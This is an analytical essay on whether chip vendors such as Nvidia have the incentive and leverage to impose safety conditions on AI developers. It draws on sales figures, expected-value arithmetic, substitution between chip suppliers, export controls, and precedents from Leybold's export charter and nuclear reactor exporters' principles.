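Anthropic gave up a promise to pause in February and paused anyway in November. The pause went beyond what its written policy required, so a customer, regulator or chip vendor could not have predicted it from the policy. A vendor that made sales conditional on published frameworks would have had to decide in February whether to keep selling to Anthropic.

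These retreats brought the developers bad publicity, which companies that never made a promise avoid. If a vendor published a standard for its customers and later relaxed it for a big order, journalists could report the change. At present, it can fill the same order without anyone noticing that it has no standard.

### What Nvidia earns, and from whom

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of it, or 93%. The gross margin was 74.8%, so about three-quarters of revenue was left after the cost of making the products. Net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion. For comparison, Kahn's newsletter reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion of revenue in a full year.

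A few customers account for much of Nvidia's revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits the data-center figure into $60.1 billion (56%) from "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from everybody else, including neoclouds. If five companies divided the hyperscale spending equally, each would have spent $12 billion in three months. Nvidia's filing for the quarter that ended in July 2025 shows that two direct customers accounted for 23% and 16% of its revenue. Direct customers are often server makers buying for somebody else, so these percentages don't show who ended up with the chips.

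Because Nvidia's sales are concentrated among a few large customers, it has fewer of them to vet but loses more revenue if it refuses one. Nvidia has also raised its supply commitments, the purchases it has promised its suppliers, from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. It has to sell many chips to cover those commitments, and a long pause by its largest customers would make that difficult.

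But some kinds of safety work are good for chip sales. If OpenAI needs 20% more computing power to monitor its models, chip vendors can sell more accelerators. A vendor can therefore sincerely support monitoring, testing and research while having a strong financial reason to oppose delays.

Bad publicity has barely affected Nvidia's forecasts so far. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) calls the scandal behind Huang's resignation on November 12 the company's most tumultuous chapter yet. Five days later, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%. The forecast is an imperfect test, because customers can't cancel large orders in five days and have few other suppliers. Still, a developer can lose subscribers the same week its chatbot frightens the public.

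### When refusing a sale pays

The difference in incentives is easier to see in numbers. Suppose that a vendor cares only about profit and has doubts about a customer's safety. It gains by refusing the sale only if

chance of being held answerable × loss if held answerable > margin on the sale

Take an order worth $10 billion at a margin of 70%, slightly below Nvidia's current one. Refusing costs the vendor $7 billion. If there is a 1% chance that the customer's model does serious harm *and* that somebody makes the vendor pay for it, the loss has to exceed

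$7 billion ÷ 0.01 = $700 billion

That is more than two and a half years of Nvidia's profit at the latest quarter's rate. No company has ever paid a penalty or judgment close to that size. On these assumptions, a vendor that looked only at its own profit would always sell.

The 1% is a guess that combines two probabilities. If the model has a 5% chance of doing serious harm, and the vendor has a 20% chance of paying when it does, the result is 1%. The vendor's chance of paying may well be lower than 20% at present, because no court has decided whether a chip vendor owes anything to people injured by its customer's model.

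A law could change the result by making the loss larger or more likely. For some real amounts, the table shows how likely payment must be before refusal becomes worthwhile. None of these amounts currently applies to chip vendors for their customers' safety.

| What the vendor would have to pay | Amount | Chance at which refusing pays |
|---|---|---|
| The highest fine for one violation of SB 53 | $1 million | Refusing never pays |
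| 3% of a year's revenue, the AI Act's usual limit for providers of general-purpose models | About $14 billion | 50% |
| Twice the value of the sale, the civil limit in US export law for a sale this large | $20 billion | 35% |
| Roughly what the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 cost BP | $65 billion | 11% |

Fines alone are a weak deterrent here, since even an export-style fine works only if the vendor expects to pay it more than a third of the time. Vendors may take export controls seriously partly because the government sometimes imposes the maximum fine. Applied Materials' $252 million settlement was twice the value of the shipments in question. Executives can also go to prison, and the government can take away a company's right to export. An executive who might go to prison doesn't just weigh the odds of a penalty against the profit, so a safety law with personal liability for false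 statements might deter more than a large fine on the company.

Liability to victims has no fixed ceiling, so it could be much larger than a fine. Victims would probably sue a rich vendor as well as the developer, especially if the developer had gone bankrupt. But they would have to prove that the sale helped cause the harm, so the vendor's chance of being held liable is low.

Insurance would make a vendor pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose a vendor were liable for up to $65 billion, with a 1% chance of paying. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $650 million. The vendor would still make the sale, which earns it $7 billion. But if the insurer halved the premium for customers that pass an outside safety test, the vendor would save $325 million by insisting on the test. However, a vendor has no reason to buy such insurance until it can be held liable,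 and insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In late 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies.

The calculation also makes refusal look more expensive than it usually is. It assumes that nobody else buys the chips. While accelerators are scarce, a vendor that turns away one customer can sell to the next in the queue. If that takes three months, and money is worth 10% a year to the vendor, the cost of refusing is only

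$7 billion × 0.10 × 0.25 = $175 million

and at a 1% chance the loss has to exceed $17.5 billion, not $700 billion. A refused customer might take its later orders elsewhere, which would matter more once supply caught up with demand. A shortage is therefore the cheapest time for a vendor to be strict.

Asking a customer for a safety commitment has a lower expected cost than refusing the sale. If the condition creates a 5% chance of losing a customer worth $7 billion, its expected cost is $350 million. If it also cuts the vendor's chance of being held answerable for a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it pays once the possible loss exceeds $70 billion. That is about what BP paid for the Deepwater Horizon spill, so the possible loss needn't be unprecedented to justify the condition.

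The same arithmetic helps explain why developers behave differently from chip vendors. Suppose Anthropic's next model would add 20% to revenue of $65 billion, or $13 billion a year. A six-week delay would then cost it about $1.5 billion. The developer is also the company people would sue first. If it estimates a 10% chance of being held responsible, and the delay removes that chance, the delay is worthwhile once the loss exceeds $15 billion. These inputs are hypothetical and favor the delay, which would at best reduce the risk. But a developer can collect the postponed gain later, and it bears more of the harm than a vendor does if something goes wrong.

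The formula describes what a company that cares only about profit would do. It leaves out the harm to everyone else, which is the reason for wanting vendors to be careful.

### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

Nvidia owns stakes in some of the developers it sells to. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI built ten gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia's systems, but in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round it invested $30 billion. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which at the same time committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, a large Nvidia customer. Nvidia has also invested in xAI, the French developer Mistral and the neocloud CoreWeave.

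Supporters of a larger role for vendors can argue that these stakes give Nvidia influence that an ordinary supplier lacks. Investors can ask questions and set terms before they pay. Nvidia's original plan for investing in OpenAI would have released money for each gigawatt built, and an investor could just as easily release money for each outside evaluation passed. An investor also loses money if a company it has invested in has a disaster, so Nvidia has some reason to want OpenAI to be careful.

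But the size of the stakes counts against this. At the February round's valuation of about $840 billion, Nvidia's $30 billion buys less than 4% of OpenAI, which is too little to overrule anybody. A 1% chance of a disaster that made the stake worthless would be an expected loss of $300 million, compared with a margin of $7 billion on the order in the example. Refusing to sell to OpenAI would also reduce the value of Nvidia's shares in it. The announcements of the OpenAI and Anthropic deals mention no safety conditions. Unless Nvidia negotiates some, its stakes seem to give it more reason to overlook a customer's shortcuts than power to stop them.

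An acquisition could give Nvidia a stronger interest in safety than these minority stakes do. Nvidia's November results included an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the company at the center of the class action against OpenAI over a break-in. If the purchase goes through, a careless customer's model could damage Nvidia's own computers, and Nvidia would know about it firsthand. Nvidia would also have to decide how hard to press a customer it partly owns.

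### Nvidia's safety team

In 2026 Nvidia began recruiting an AI safety and security team. The Next Web's *Nvidia is building an AI safety team* describes the job advertisements, which Business Insider found. Nvidia was looking for a senior engineer as "founding technical leader", a security researcher, an evaluation engineer and a manager. They would vet AI agents before deployment and build AI tools that repair flaws in software.

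The Next Web sees a commercial motive in this. Companies won't give an AI agent access to sensitive data unless they trust it, and every company that adopts one needs computing power. Open-weight models spread AI further, and the advertisements call them "foundational" to American leadership. Nvidia had also just helped found the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of 120 companies that builds open-source security tools. Critics reply that open models have weaker safeguards than closed ones of similar ability.

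A commercial motive doesn't make the work worthless, since developers also sell more when people trust their models. The team's remit matters more here. Its job is to make AI agents and software safer, and the advertisements don't mention examining how buyers of accelerators train their models. Martin reports that Nvidia's compliance announcement of November 30 included a different team, which will test the national-security risk of products, services *and customers*. Nvidia has therefore decided that customers can be a risk worth studying, but this team will study the national-security risk that has brought the company before Congress.

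### What Nvidia has lobbied for

Regulation has cost Nvidia far more than its customers' accidents have, so the company has good reason to oppose new rules. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

Nvidia had fought the Diffusion Rule three months earlier, in January. The day the Biden administration published it, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it "in secret and without proper legislative review". He argued that it would weaken America's lead by controlling technology already common in gaming computers. Finkle had a point about procedure, since the administration had only days left in office, but the rule's caps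 would also have limited Nvidia's sales. Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act when the Senate took it up later that year, saying it addressed a problem that didn't exist, so its objection in January went beyond the lack of legislative review.

In opposing chip tracking, the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly doubted location checks that Nvidia's own staff reportedly called feasible in private. A trade association lets its members resist a rule without objecting under their own names.

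In November 2026 Nvidia said it would apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide and, as Martin reports, urged Congress to give them "statutory authorization". It also said Congress and the administration should decide which chips countries of concern can buy, and how many. Bloomberg described this as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

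Nvidia may have learned from Megaspeed, but self-interest could also explain the change. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress was moving toward agreement on limiting chip exports to China, and lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The same day, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) announced that three House chairmen were again asking Huang and Nvidia's general counsel to appear. A company that expects a law can usually get more favorable terms by supporting it. The change also cost Nvidia little, because its forecast for the next quarter already assumed no sales of data-center processors to China.

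Nvidia's partners bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

Nvidia would probably resist a safety rule for chip customers harder than it resisted most of these rules, because it would fall mainly on the American companies that provide much of its revenue. Developers have more reason to accept safety rules, since they already face many of them and want their competitors to face them too. The principles Amodei proposes for legislation include risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators with the same access as employees (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier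 Essay*). Nvidia has not asked Congress for comparable rules for itself as a chip seller.

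## Whether a refusal to sell would change what customers do

A vendor that refused to supply a careless developer might achieve nothing, because the developer could buy chips from somebody else. Jensen Huang used a version of this argument against export controls in May 2025, when he called them "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% while local competitors grew. The strength of the argument depends on how easily a customer can replace a vendor, which varies a lot.

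### Who makes the chips and who owns them

Analysts often count compute in "H100 equivalents". The H100 was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. The research group Epoch AI uses this unit in its database *AI Chip Sales*, where most estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. The unit also ignores differences in memory and software. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives these shipments for the last quarter of 2025:

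| Vendor | H100 equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google (TPU) | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon (Trainium) | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million over the whole year, or 5.75 million a quarter on average, so Google's third-quarter output was roughly a third of Nvidia's quarterly average.

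Ownership is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter, and Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Nvidia could therefore cut off OpenAI only by persuading Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud providers to drop one of their largest tenants.

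### Which developers depend on Nvidia

The compute figures below are rough estimates for the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Most of the alternatives come from Peake's survey *AI Chip Architectures*.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Main chips | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | Google TPU | Nvidia chips, which Google also buys |
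| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Nvidia | AMD (6 gigawatts agreed), custom chips from Broadcom, Cerebras for serving users |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU, Nvidia | Already uses three vendors |
| Meta's AI laboratory | About 1 million | Nvidia | AMD (6 gigawatts agreed), custom chips from Broadcom |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Nvidia | Few so far |

On these figures, Nvidia could do the most damage to xAI and the least to Google. Its hold on OpenAI and Meta is strong but weakening. Broadcom says its custom chips for both companies are ramping up, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Anthropic expects 5 gigawatts of chip capacity through Broadcom next year and 10 more the year after, according to Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*. By comparison, OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was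 1.9 gigawatts. As Anthropic buys more TPUs, leverage over it shifts from Nvidia to Google. But Google competes with Anthropic, so a refusal to sell on safety grounds would look suspicious.

If a vendor won't sell to a developer, the developer can also rent that vendor's chips from someone else. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If a direct competitor will rent out a data center at the right price, a refusal by Nvidia alone probably wouldn't stop a rich developer from using Nvidia's chips.

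### The cost of changing chips

Tools such as PyTorch let researchers write most of a model once and run it on several kinds of chip. But the fastest low-level routines, the tools for finding faults, and the code that moves data between thousands of chips are usually specific to one vendor. Nvidia's CUDA is the most mature of these vendor-specific platforms. A developer that changes vendors has to rewrite the low-level routines, tune them, and check that the model still gives the same answers.

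Running a model on several vendors' chips can introduce errors. Anthropic, which runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, reported in September 2025 that three bugs had made Claude's answers worse for weeks. One was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips, and it sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

Much of the work of switching to another vendor's chips costs the same however many chips a developer uses. If a switch takes 50 engineers one year and costs $50 million, it would add 0.1% to the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, but 50% to the compute bill of a lab that spends $100 million a year.

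This is one reason why smaller groups stay with Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts mentions of AI chips in open research papers. In a year, mentions of AMD rose from 251 to 472 and those of Huawei's Ascend 910 from 137 to 213, but Nvidia is still far ahead. Papers are an imperfect guide to what companies use, though small laboratories often hire from the universities that produce them.

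Large customers can bargain by threatening to switch to alternative chips. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* estimates that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it had installed any TPUs. A developer that can win a discount this way could also use the threat to resist a safety condition.

### Shortages, new generations and old chips

A chip shortage gives each vendor more leverage, because the other vendors have few chips to spare. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) attributes the current shortage to limits on manufacturing, advanced packaging and memory. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. According to an industry analyst cited by Epoch AI, a lack of TPUs has forced even Google to buy Nvidia chips in large quantities.

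But chips aren't the only thing in short supply. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that the company could "ship significantly more" chips and wondered whether customers could install them in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). When data-center space is the bottleneck, every vendor values a customer that has secured a building, so one vendor's refusal to sell hurts that customer less.

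New hardware helps vendors keep their leverage. Nvidia's Rubin generation brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. If that holds in practice, a developer that can get only Blackwells for a 100-megawatt site has less than a fifth of the compute of a competitor with Rubins at a site of the same size. A vendor could therefore put pressure on a customer by withholding only the newest generation.

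A developer that stopped receiving new chips would quickly fall behind its competitors. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. A developer that had kept pace with that growth and then got no more chips would have about 30% of the compute it needed to keep its place after one year, and 9% after two. A refusal to sell can therefore push a careless developer out of the lead without making it any less dangerous, because it could still train dangerous models on the chips it had.

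### Chinese chips as a substitute

Huawei could not replace Nvidia for a large American developer. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output and about half of what OpenAI already had at the end of 2025. Huawei's best chip this year has half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an accelerator. Huawei's CANN software is also far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. An American developer would also face legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach export rules.

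Chinese developers are in a different position, because their government wants them to replace Nvidia anyway. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that H200 shipments were held up by regulatory uncertainty and that Huawei forecast $12 billion in AI chip revenue, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. According to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026), domestic chips had more than half of the Chinese market by July, but Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models.

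The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with Huawei engineers on site. It could not complete a successful run, so it trained on Nvidia chips and kept Huawei's for answering users. A refusal by Nvidia would therefore still hinder Chinese developers more in training models than in running them.

### The effect of a refusal in numbers

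The expected benefit of refusing a customer is

Harm avoided = (1 − chance the buyer finds a substitute) × chance of harm × size of harm

Take a small laboratory that rents 2,000 Nvidia accelerators from one neocloud and has never used anything else. Suppose that it has a 40% chance of finding a substitute, a 1% chance of causing serious harm if it gets the chips, and that the harm would cost $5 billion. Refusing it avoids

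0.6 × 0.01 × $5 billion = $30 million

Now take a large laboratory that already uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. It has a 95% chance of replacing what Nvidia withholds, a 5% chance of causing serious harm, and the harm would cost $100 billion:

0.05 × 0.05 × $100 billion = $250 million

A refusal is much less likely to stop the large laboratory, but it avoids about eight times as much expected harm because far more is at stake. This result depends heavily on the laboratory's chance of finding a substitute, which nobody can estimate to within a few percentage points. If that chance is 99.5% rather than 95%, the benefit falls to $25 million. Refusal is therefore not necessarily pointless, even if someone else would almost certainly sell to a large developer.

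The formula also leaves out the next customer in the queue. During a shortage, the vendor sells the refused chips to somebody else, so the benefit of refusing shrinks by whatever harm that buyer might do, and disappears if that buyer is just as careless. The formula also assumes that a refused developer either finds other chips immediately or never does, when it may find them six months later. That delay reduces harm only if somebody uses the time, for example to finish a safety test or pass a law.

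Its most important omission is that a vendor can threaten to refuse, and a customer may give in. Suppose that Nvidia tells the large laboratory to accept an outside safety test or lose its allocation. The test would halve the chance of harm, from 5% to 2.5%, and there is a 50% chance that the laboratory agrees. The expected benefit is

0.5 × 0.025 × $100 billion = $1.25 billion

which is five times the benefit of an outright refusal, even if the threat achieves nothing when the laboratory says no. The laboratory may well agree even though it could buy elsewhere, because a test that takes three weeks is cheaper than moving a third of its work to other chips. A customer's ability to leave matters less than whether leaving costs it more than complying. This favors cheap conditions such as an outside test, and it suggests that a demand to pause training for a year would mostly send customers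 to other vendors.

### Refusing even if others would sell

Some people would say that a vendor shouldn't supply a reckless developer even if refusing would change nothing. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, an unemployed chemist who can take a job in a laboratory that makes chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, a more eager chemist will take the job and work faster. On a simple calculation of consequences, he should accept. Williams thought this was wrong because it treats George's convictions as just one more item in the calculation. Kutz's account of complicity leads to a similar view.

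One objection to the excuse that a competitor would make the sale anyway is that competing vendors can all use it. If Nvidia sells because AMD would, and AMD sells because Nvidia would, both are right about each other, yet the developer gets its chips from two vendors that each claim their own sales make no difference.

But the reply is weaker for chips than for weapons. George knows what the laboratory makes, whereas a chip vendor usually knows only that a customer might be careless, and selling to such a customer isn't wrong in itself. The reply becomes persuasive once the vendor has good evidence that a developer has dropped its tests. A company's conscience is also harder to make sense of than a chemist's, though the employees who would ship the order have convictions. The reply gives a vendor a reason to refuse, but it can't justify a policy meant to make AI safer, because that policy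 has to achieve its purpose.

### One vendor, all vendors, foundries and states

| Who refuses | What the developer can still do | What holds the refuser back |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia alone | Buy from Google, Amazon or AMD, or rent Nvidia chips | Cloud providers may not cooperate |
| All vendors outside China | Use the chips it has, or rent from a provider that defies the vendors | Antitrust law, unless a statute requires the refusal |
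| TSMC | Rent or buy any chip that TSMC makes for others | It knows who designed a chip, not who will use it |
| The US government | Move abroad, or use smuggled chips | It needs legal authority and political support |

A refusal by every vendor would make a large difference to a developer with three suppliers. If it cut the developer's chance of finding a substitute from 95% to 40%, the harm avoided in the example would rise from $250 million to $3 billion. This would be hard to arrange because Google and Amazon would have to take part, and both train models that compete with their customers' models.

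A foundry such as TSMC could affect several AI chip vendors at once, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips all draw on the same advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity, which Epoch AI tracks by quarter. But TSMC can refuse only companies that order from it. It could block a developer's custom design, but it can't tell which of the Nvidia chips it makes will be rented to a careless customer of a cloud provider.

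Cutting off a company's foundry supply can work when the company designs its own chips. In late 2024, after analysts found a TSMC-made part in a Huawei accelerator, TSMC stopped supplying the suspected middleman, and the US government ordered it to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Huawei's next generation relies much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC, an inferior substitute. Epoch AI notes that the Ascend 950 uses two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimeters each, while its predecessor used two of about 665, probably because SMIC makes too many defective chips at the larger size.

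People disagree about how well the state's refusal to sell, in the form of export controls, has worked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the controls are holding Huawei back. It estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projects that they will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that tighter controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production and more efficient models, some of them now trained on domestic chips. Both findings can be true, since a country can progress rapidly and still fall further behind a faster competitor. The second is also only a correlation, and China was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls began. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling from foreign suppliers among the risks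 of governing compute.

Chinese developers, with about a twentieth of the world's compute, have produced open models that Epoch AI describes as "not too far behind in quality". Export controls have reduced China's compute far more than they have reduced what its models can do, which is what matters for safety. The controls were never meant to make Chinese developers more careful, and there is no evidence that they have.

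### Evidence that would show real leverage

The best evidence would be a case in which a vendor delayed or withheld chips over safety and the customer then changed a test, a safeguard or a release date. No such case is publicly known, but there are some commercial ones. In 2023 Nvidia asked the big cloud companies to lease servers containing its chips back to it, so that it could rent them to its own customers. Microsoft, Google and Oracle agreed. Amazon held out until November, then joined even though it has its own accelerators. It may have given in because it needed Nvidia's chips or because Nvidia improved the terms.

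Jonathan Ross, then head of the chip start-up Groq, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that customers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia learned they were talking to competitors. If he was right, Nvidia's control over allocation affected how customers behaved, but Ross was a competitor himself, and Huang has said that Nvidia allocates its chips fairly. Peake notes that Nvidia has since absorbed Groq's team in a deal worth $20 billion.

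In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry on ethical grounds, after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. If it did, the surveillance continued without Microsoft, as the substitution argument predicts. But a database of recordings is much easier to move than a training run, so a chip vendor's refusal might have more effect.

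Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement and its Asian white list could soon provide a better test. Researchers could count how many of the affected companies comply, how many switch to AMD or Chinese chips, and how many rent from somebody else. Comparing these companies with American neoclouds, which face neither measure, would help separate Nvidia's influence from changes the companies would have made anyway. High compliance would show that Nvidia can change how customers handle their chips. To show that it can also change how they test their models, researchers would need a similar comparison for a safety condition, which no vendor has yet imposed.

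## How suppliers in other dual-use industries have policed their buyers

The best evidence of what happens when suppliers police their buyers comes from other industries. Makers of vacuum pumps, nuclear reactors, ordinary chips and synthetic DNA all sell dual-use goods and have had to decide which buyers to turn away. Most of their rules concern security. Only the reactor makers also agreed to consider how safely customers would use their products.

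### Leybold's charter

Leybold, a German maker of vacuum pumps, also made furnaces and welding machines in the 1980s. Ordinary factories use such equipment, but so do countries that want to enrich uranium or shape it for weapons. During the 1970s and 1980s, Leybold exported to nuclear programs in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa that were closed to international inspectors, according to *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002). After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) linked two of Leybold's welding machines to Iraq's secret uranium enrichment program.

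Nobody has settled how much Leybold knew. Albright and Gray (1993), in *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic*, report that Iraqi officials hid their purpose when they visited the company in 1982. The inspectors first suspected that the welders had special fittings for enrichment equipment, but later called Leybold's denial "plausible". Albright's later account is less favorable, citing an Iraqi report on negotiations in the mid-1980s that indicates Leybold officials knew Iraq wanted a foundry to make uranium metal for weapons. Iraq did not buy that foundry from Leybold, and American and German investigations led to no successful prosecutions.

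Leybold changed its practices anyway. It had lost business in Japan and the United States because of press reports, and Germany was tightening its export laws after a series of scandals. In October 1990 the company brought in new managers under Horst Heidsieck and fired some of its staff. It opened an export control office in May 1991 and announced a charter in March 1992. The charter put nonproliferation above commercial interests and ruled out even legal exports if Leybold had reason to believe that the buyer would use the goods for nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them. This rule applied mainly to countries that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or had not opened all their nuclear activities to the IAEA.

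Leybold's staff had to fill in a form at each major stage of a sale. One form had 26 questions, including whether an intermediary was involved and whether the buyer kept Leybold's staff out of other parts of its plant. The shipping department could not release anything without the export control office's signature, even to a customer in Germany. German law now made one named executive at each company personally answerable for the company's export violations, and at Leybold this was Heidsieck. By 1993 the office had handled about 3,500 cases and turned down many orders.

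In 1992 Leybold refused to sell Israel's Soreq nuclear research center spare parts for about 100 pumps it had supplied over 20 years, although German law allowed the sale. Soreq replied that nobody else sold compatible heating elements and that some pumps might stop working permanently. That summer Leybold also refused to start up a furnace it had already sold to India, and it paid a substantial penalty for breaking the contract. In another case it refused an order from India, then refused the same request when it came from a trading company in Bangkok and later from a firm in Moscow.

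Leybold estimated that the policy lost it tens of millions of Deutsche marks in business, which it expected to recover in other markets. There is no evidence that its refusals stopped a weapons program, and India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Albright calls the system exemplary, but he relied heavily on what company officials told him. Still, the letters from Israel and India show that Leybold did turn away lawful customers.

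The company also found that governments were poor sources of information. Neither Germany nor the United States had a central database of front companies, and much of what they knew was classified. At least 30 years later, Nvidia made a similar complaint, that the Commerce Department had not shared its suspicions about Megaspeed.

Leybold's *Declaration of the Enduser* shows that the company was still questioning its customers in 2017. The form compares vacuum with water, compressed air and electricity, which can all indirectly help a weapons program. Nvidia similarly argues that its chips are general-purpose products, but Leybold gives the comparison as a reason for asking the customer to sign.

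### The reactor exporters' principles

The closest parallel to a safety commitment about customers comes from the companies that export nuclear power plants. In 2008, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace brought them together to agree on common standards. George Perkovich and Brian Radzinsky, who worked there, give the reasons in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 90* (2012). No international agreement covered all the risks of exporting reactors. Vendors might lower their standards to win contracts, or because they suspected that their rivals already had. An accident at any company's plant would also damage the whole industry, so each vendor had a reason to care about its rivals' customers.

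Eleven companies worked on the text over three years, according to the *History* (2020) published by JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. Competition lawyers attended every meeting to keep the discussion away from commercial secrets. The companies were two weeks from announcing the result when the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant. They postponed the launch until September so that the text would not look like a hasty response to the accident, and used the time to strengthen what it said about emergency planning.

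In the *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015), a later version, vendors say they expect a customer's country to have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, or to have said that it will before the plant starts operating. Before signing a contract, each vendor must also make "a reasonable judgment" that the country has, or will have in time:

- the laws, regulator and organizations needed for a safe nuclear program, following IAEA guidance
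- the industry to support the plant over its lifetime
- a credible plan for spent fuel and radioactive waste
- a legal system that would compensate the public promptly after an accident

Nuclear vendors have avoided two of the problems that chip vendors would face. They don't have to be expert inspectors, because they can rely on the buyer country's self-assessment or on an outside review, such as one that the IAEA organizes. They also avoid the antitrust problem of a joint boycott, because each vendor makes its own judgment.

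But the principles are voluntary and "create no legal duty". Each company assessed its own compliance and discussed it with the others at meetings every six months. The project's secretariat then published a summary without company names. Perkovich and Radzinsky conceded in the NEA article that self-assessment without published findings is the least credible kind of monitoring, and hoped the companies would become more open.

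By 2016 twelve companies had adopted the principles of conduct for nuclear power plant exporters, including Westinghouse, Areva and a subsidiary of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. China National Nuclear Corporation had helped draft the principles but did not adopt them. Carnegie suspended the project that year, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*. Three Japanese vendors still declared their commitment on a Japan Atomic Industrial Forum page from 2020. No vendor is known to have turned down a customer because of the principles, although the project's anonymous summaries would have made a refusal hard to notice.

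The best test was Egypt, where Rosatom signed a $30 billion contract in December 2017 to build four reactors. Schepers (2019), in *Russia's Nuclear Energy Exports*, found that Egypt had not ratified any of the main conventions on nuclear safety and security. Russia's framework agreements with its customers generally required only membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and few other suppliers officially asked for more. Schepers also notes that the suppliers resisted calls to make the safety convention compulsory.

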